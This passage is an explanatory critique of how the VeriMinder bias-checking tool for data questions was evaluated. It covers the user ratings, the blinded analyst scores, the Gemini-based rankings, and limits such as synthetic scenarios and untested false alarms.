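VeriMinder doesn't calculate the score when someone uses it, because there are too many possible questions to search. Instead, it uses the critics' ratings in place of the information and a concise, structured set of instructions in place of the short description. Mohole and Galhotra acknowledge that these substitutes are not mathematically equivalent to the formula. They tested the formula only on small artificial datasets, so those results are not evidence that the software works.

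### What the tests of VeriMinder measured

In the first test, 63 people recruited online tried VeriMinder on prepared scenarios. Of these, 82.5% gave it 4 or 5 out of 5 for improving the analysis, and 74.6% did so for the quality of its suggestions. Only 61.9% gave the scenarios 4 or 5 for realism. The test had no comparison group. VeriMinder also tells users what was wrong with their original question, so some people's ratings may reflect that explanation more than the result.

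In the second test, two data analysts from American software companies rated the questions produced by five systems for 59 scenarios, without knowing which system was which. VeriMinder averaged 7.87 out of 10 for accuracy, compared with about 4.9 for a system that simply translated the original question into a query. The 60.4% difference is between the analysts' ratings and does not mean that the answers were 60% more accurate.

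The strongest competitor only produced variations of the original question and did not look for biases. VeriMinder's accuracy rating was 22.1% higher, which puts the competitor's at about 6.4. So asking the question in several ways accounts for roughly half of the improvement over plain querying, and VeriMinder's other features account for the rest. Two analysts are too few to show what analysts in general think.

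For the third test, a language model, Gemini Flash 2.0, ranked the same five systems on another 100 scenarios. It put VeriMinder first for overall usefulness in 66% of them. All five systems also ran on this model, so a preference for its own style wouldn't obviously favour any of them. On 15 examples, Gemini's rankings correlated with human judgements at 0.74.

All the scenarios came from a set of 164 decisions written by data analytics experts. Mohole and Galhotra paired each decision with a question from BIRD-DEV, a public collection for testing database software. They matched the texts by shared words, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. A decision about risky loans could therefore be paired with a question about large loans because both mention loans. The loan example comes from this set, so perhaps no analyst ever asked that question to find risky accounts.

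This is a reasonable way to create practice material, but it can't show how often real questions are biased. The people who wrote the questions weren't trying to make those decisions, so some mismatch between question and decision is almost inevitable. This method may also make VeriMinder look more useful than it would be in an office, where people choose their own questions with a decision in mind.

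The tests also don't show how often VeriMinder would raise a false alarm, because nobody first sorted the questions into good and bad ones. A system that checks for 53 biases could probably find something to criticise in almost any question. If it often objected to sensible questions, users might ignore it or spend time on alternatives that are no better.

None of the tests measured whether anyone made a different decision. The online participants and the analysts rated questions and results, and the language model ranked them, but nobody had to choose which loans to review or which costs to cut. A bank could test this by giving VeriMinder to a random half of its analysts and comparing how many of the loans each half picked for review later defaulted.
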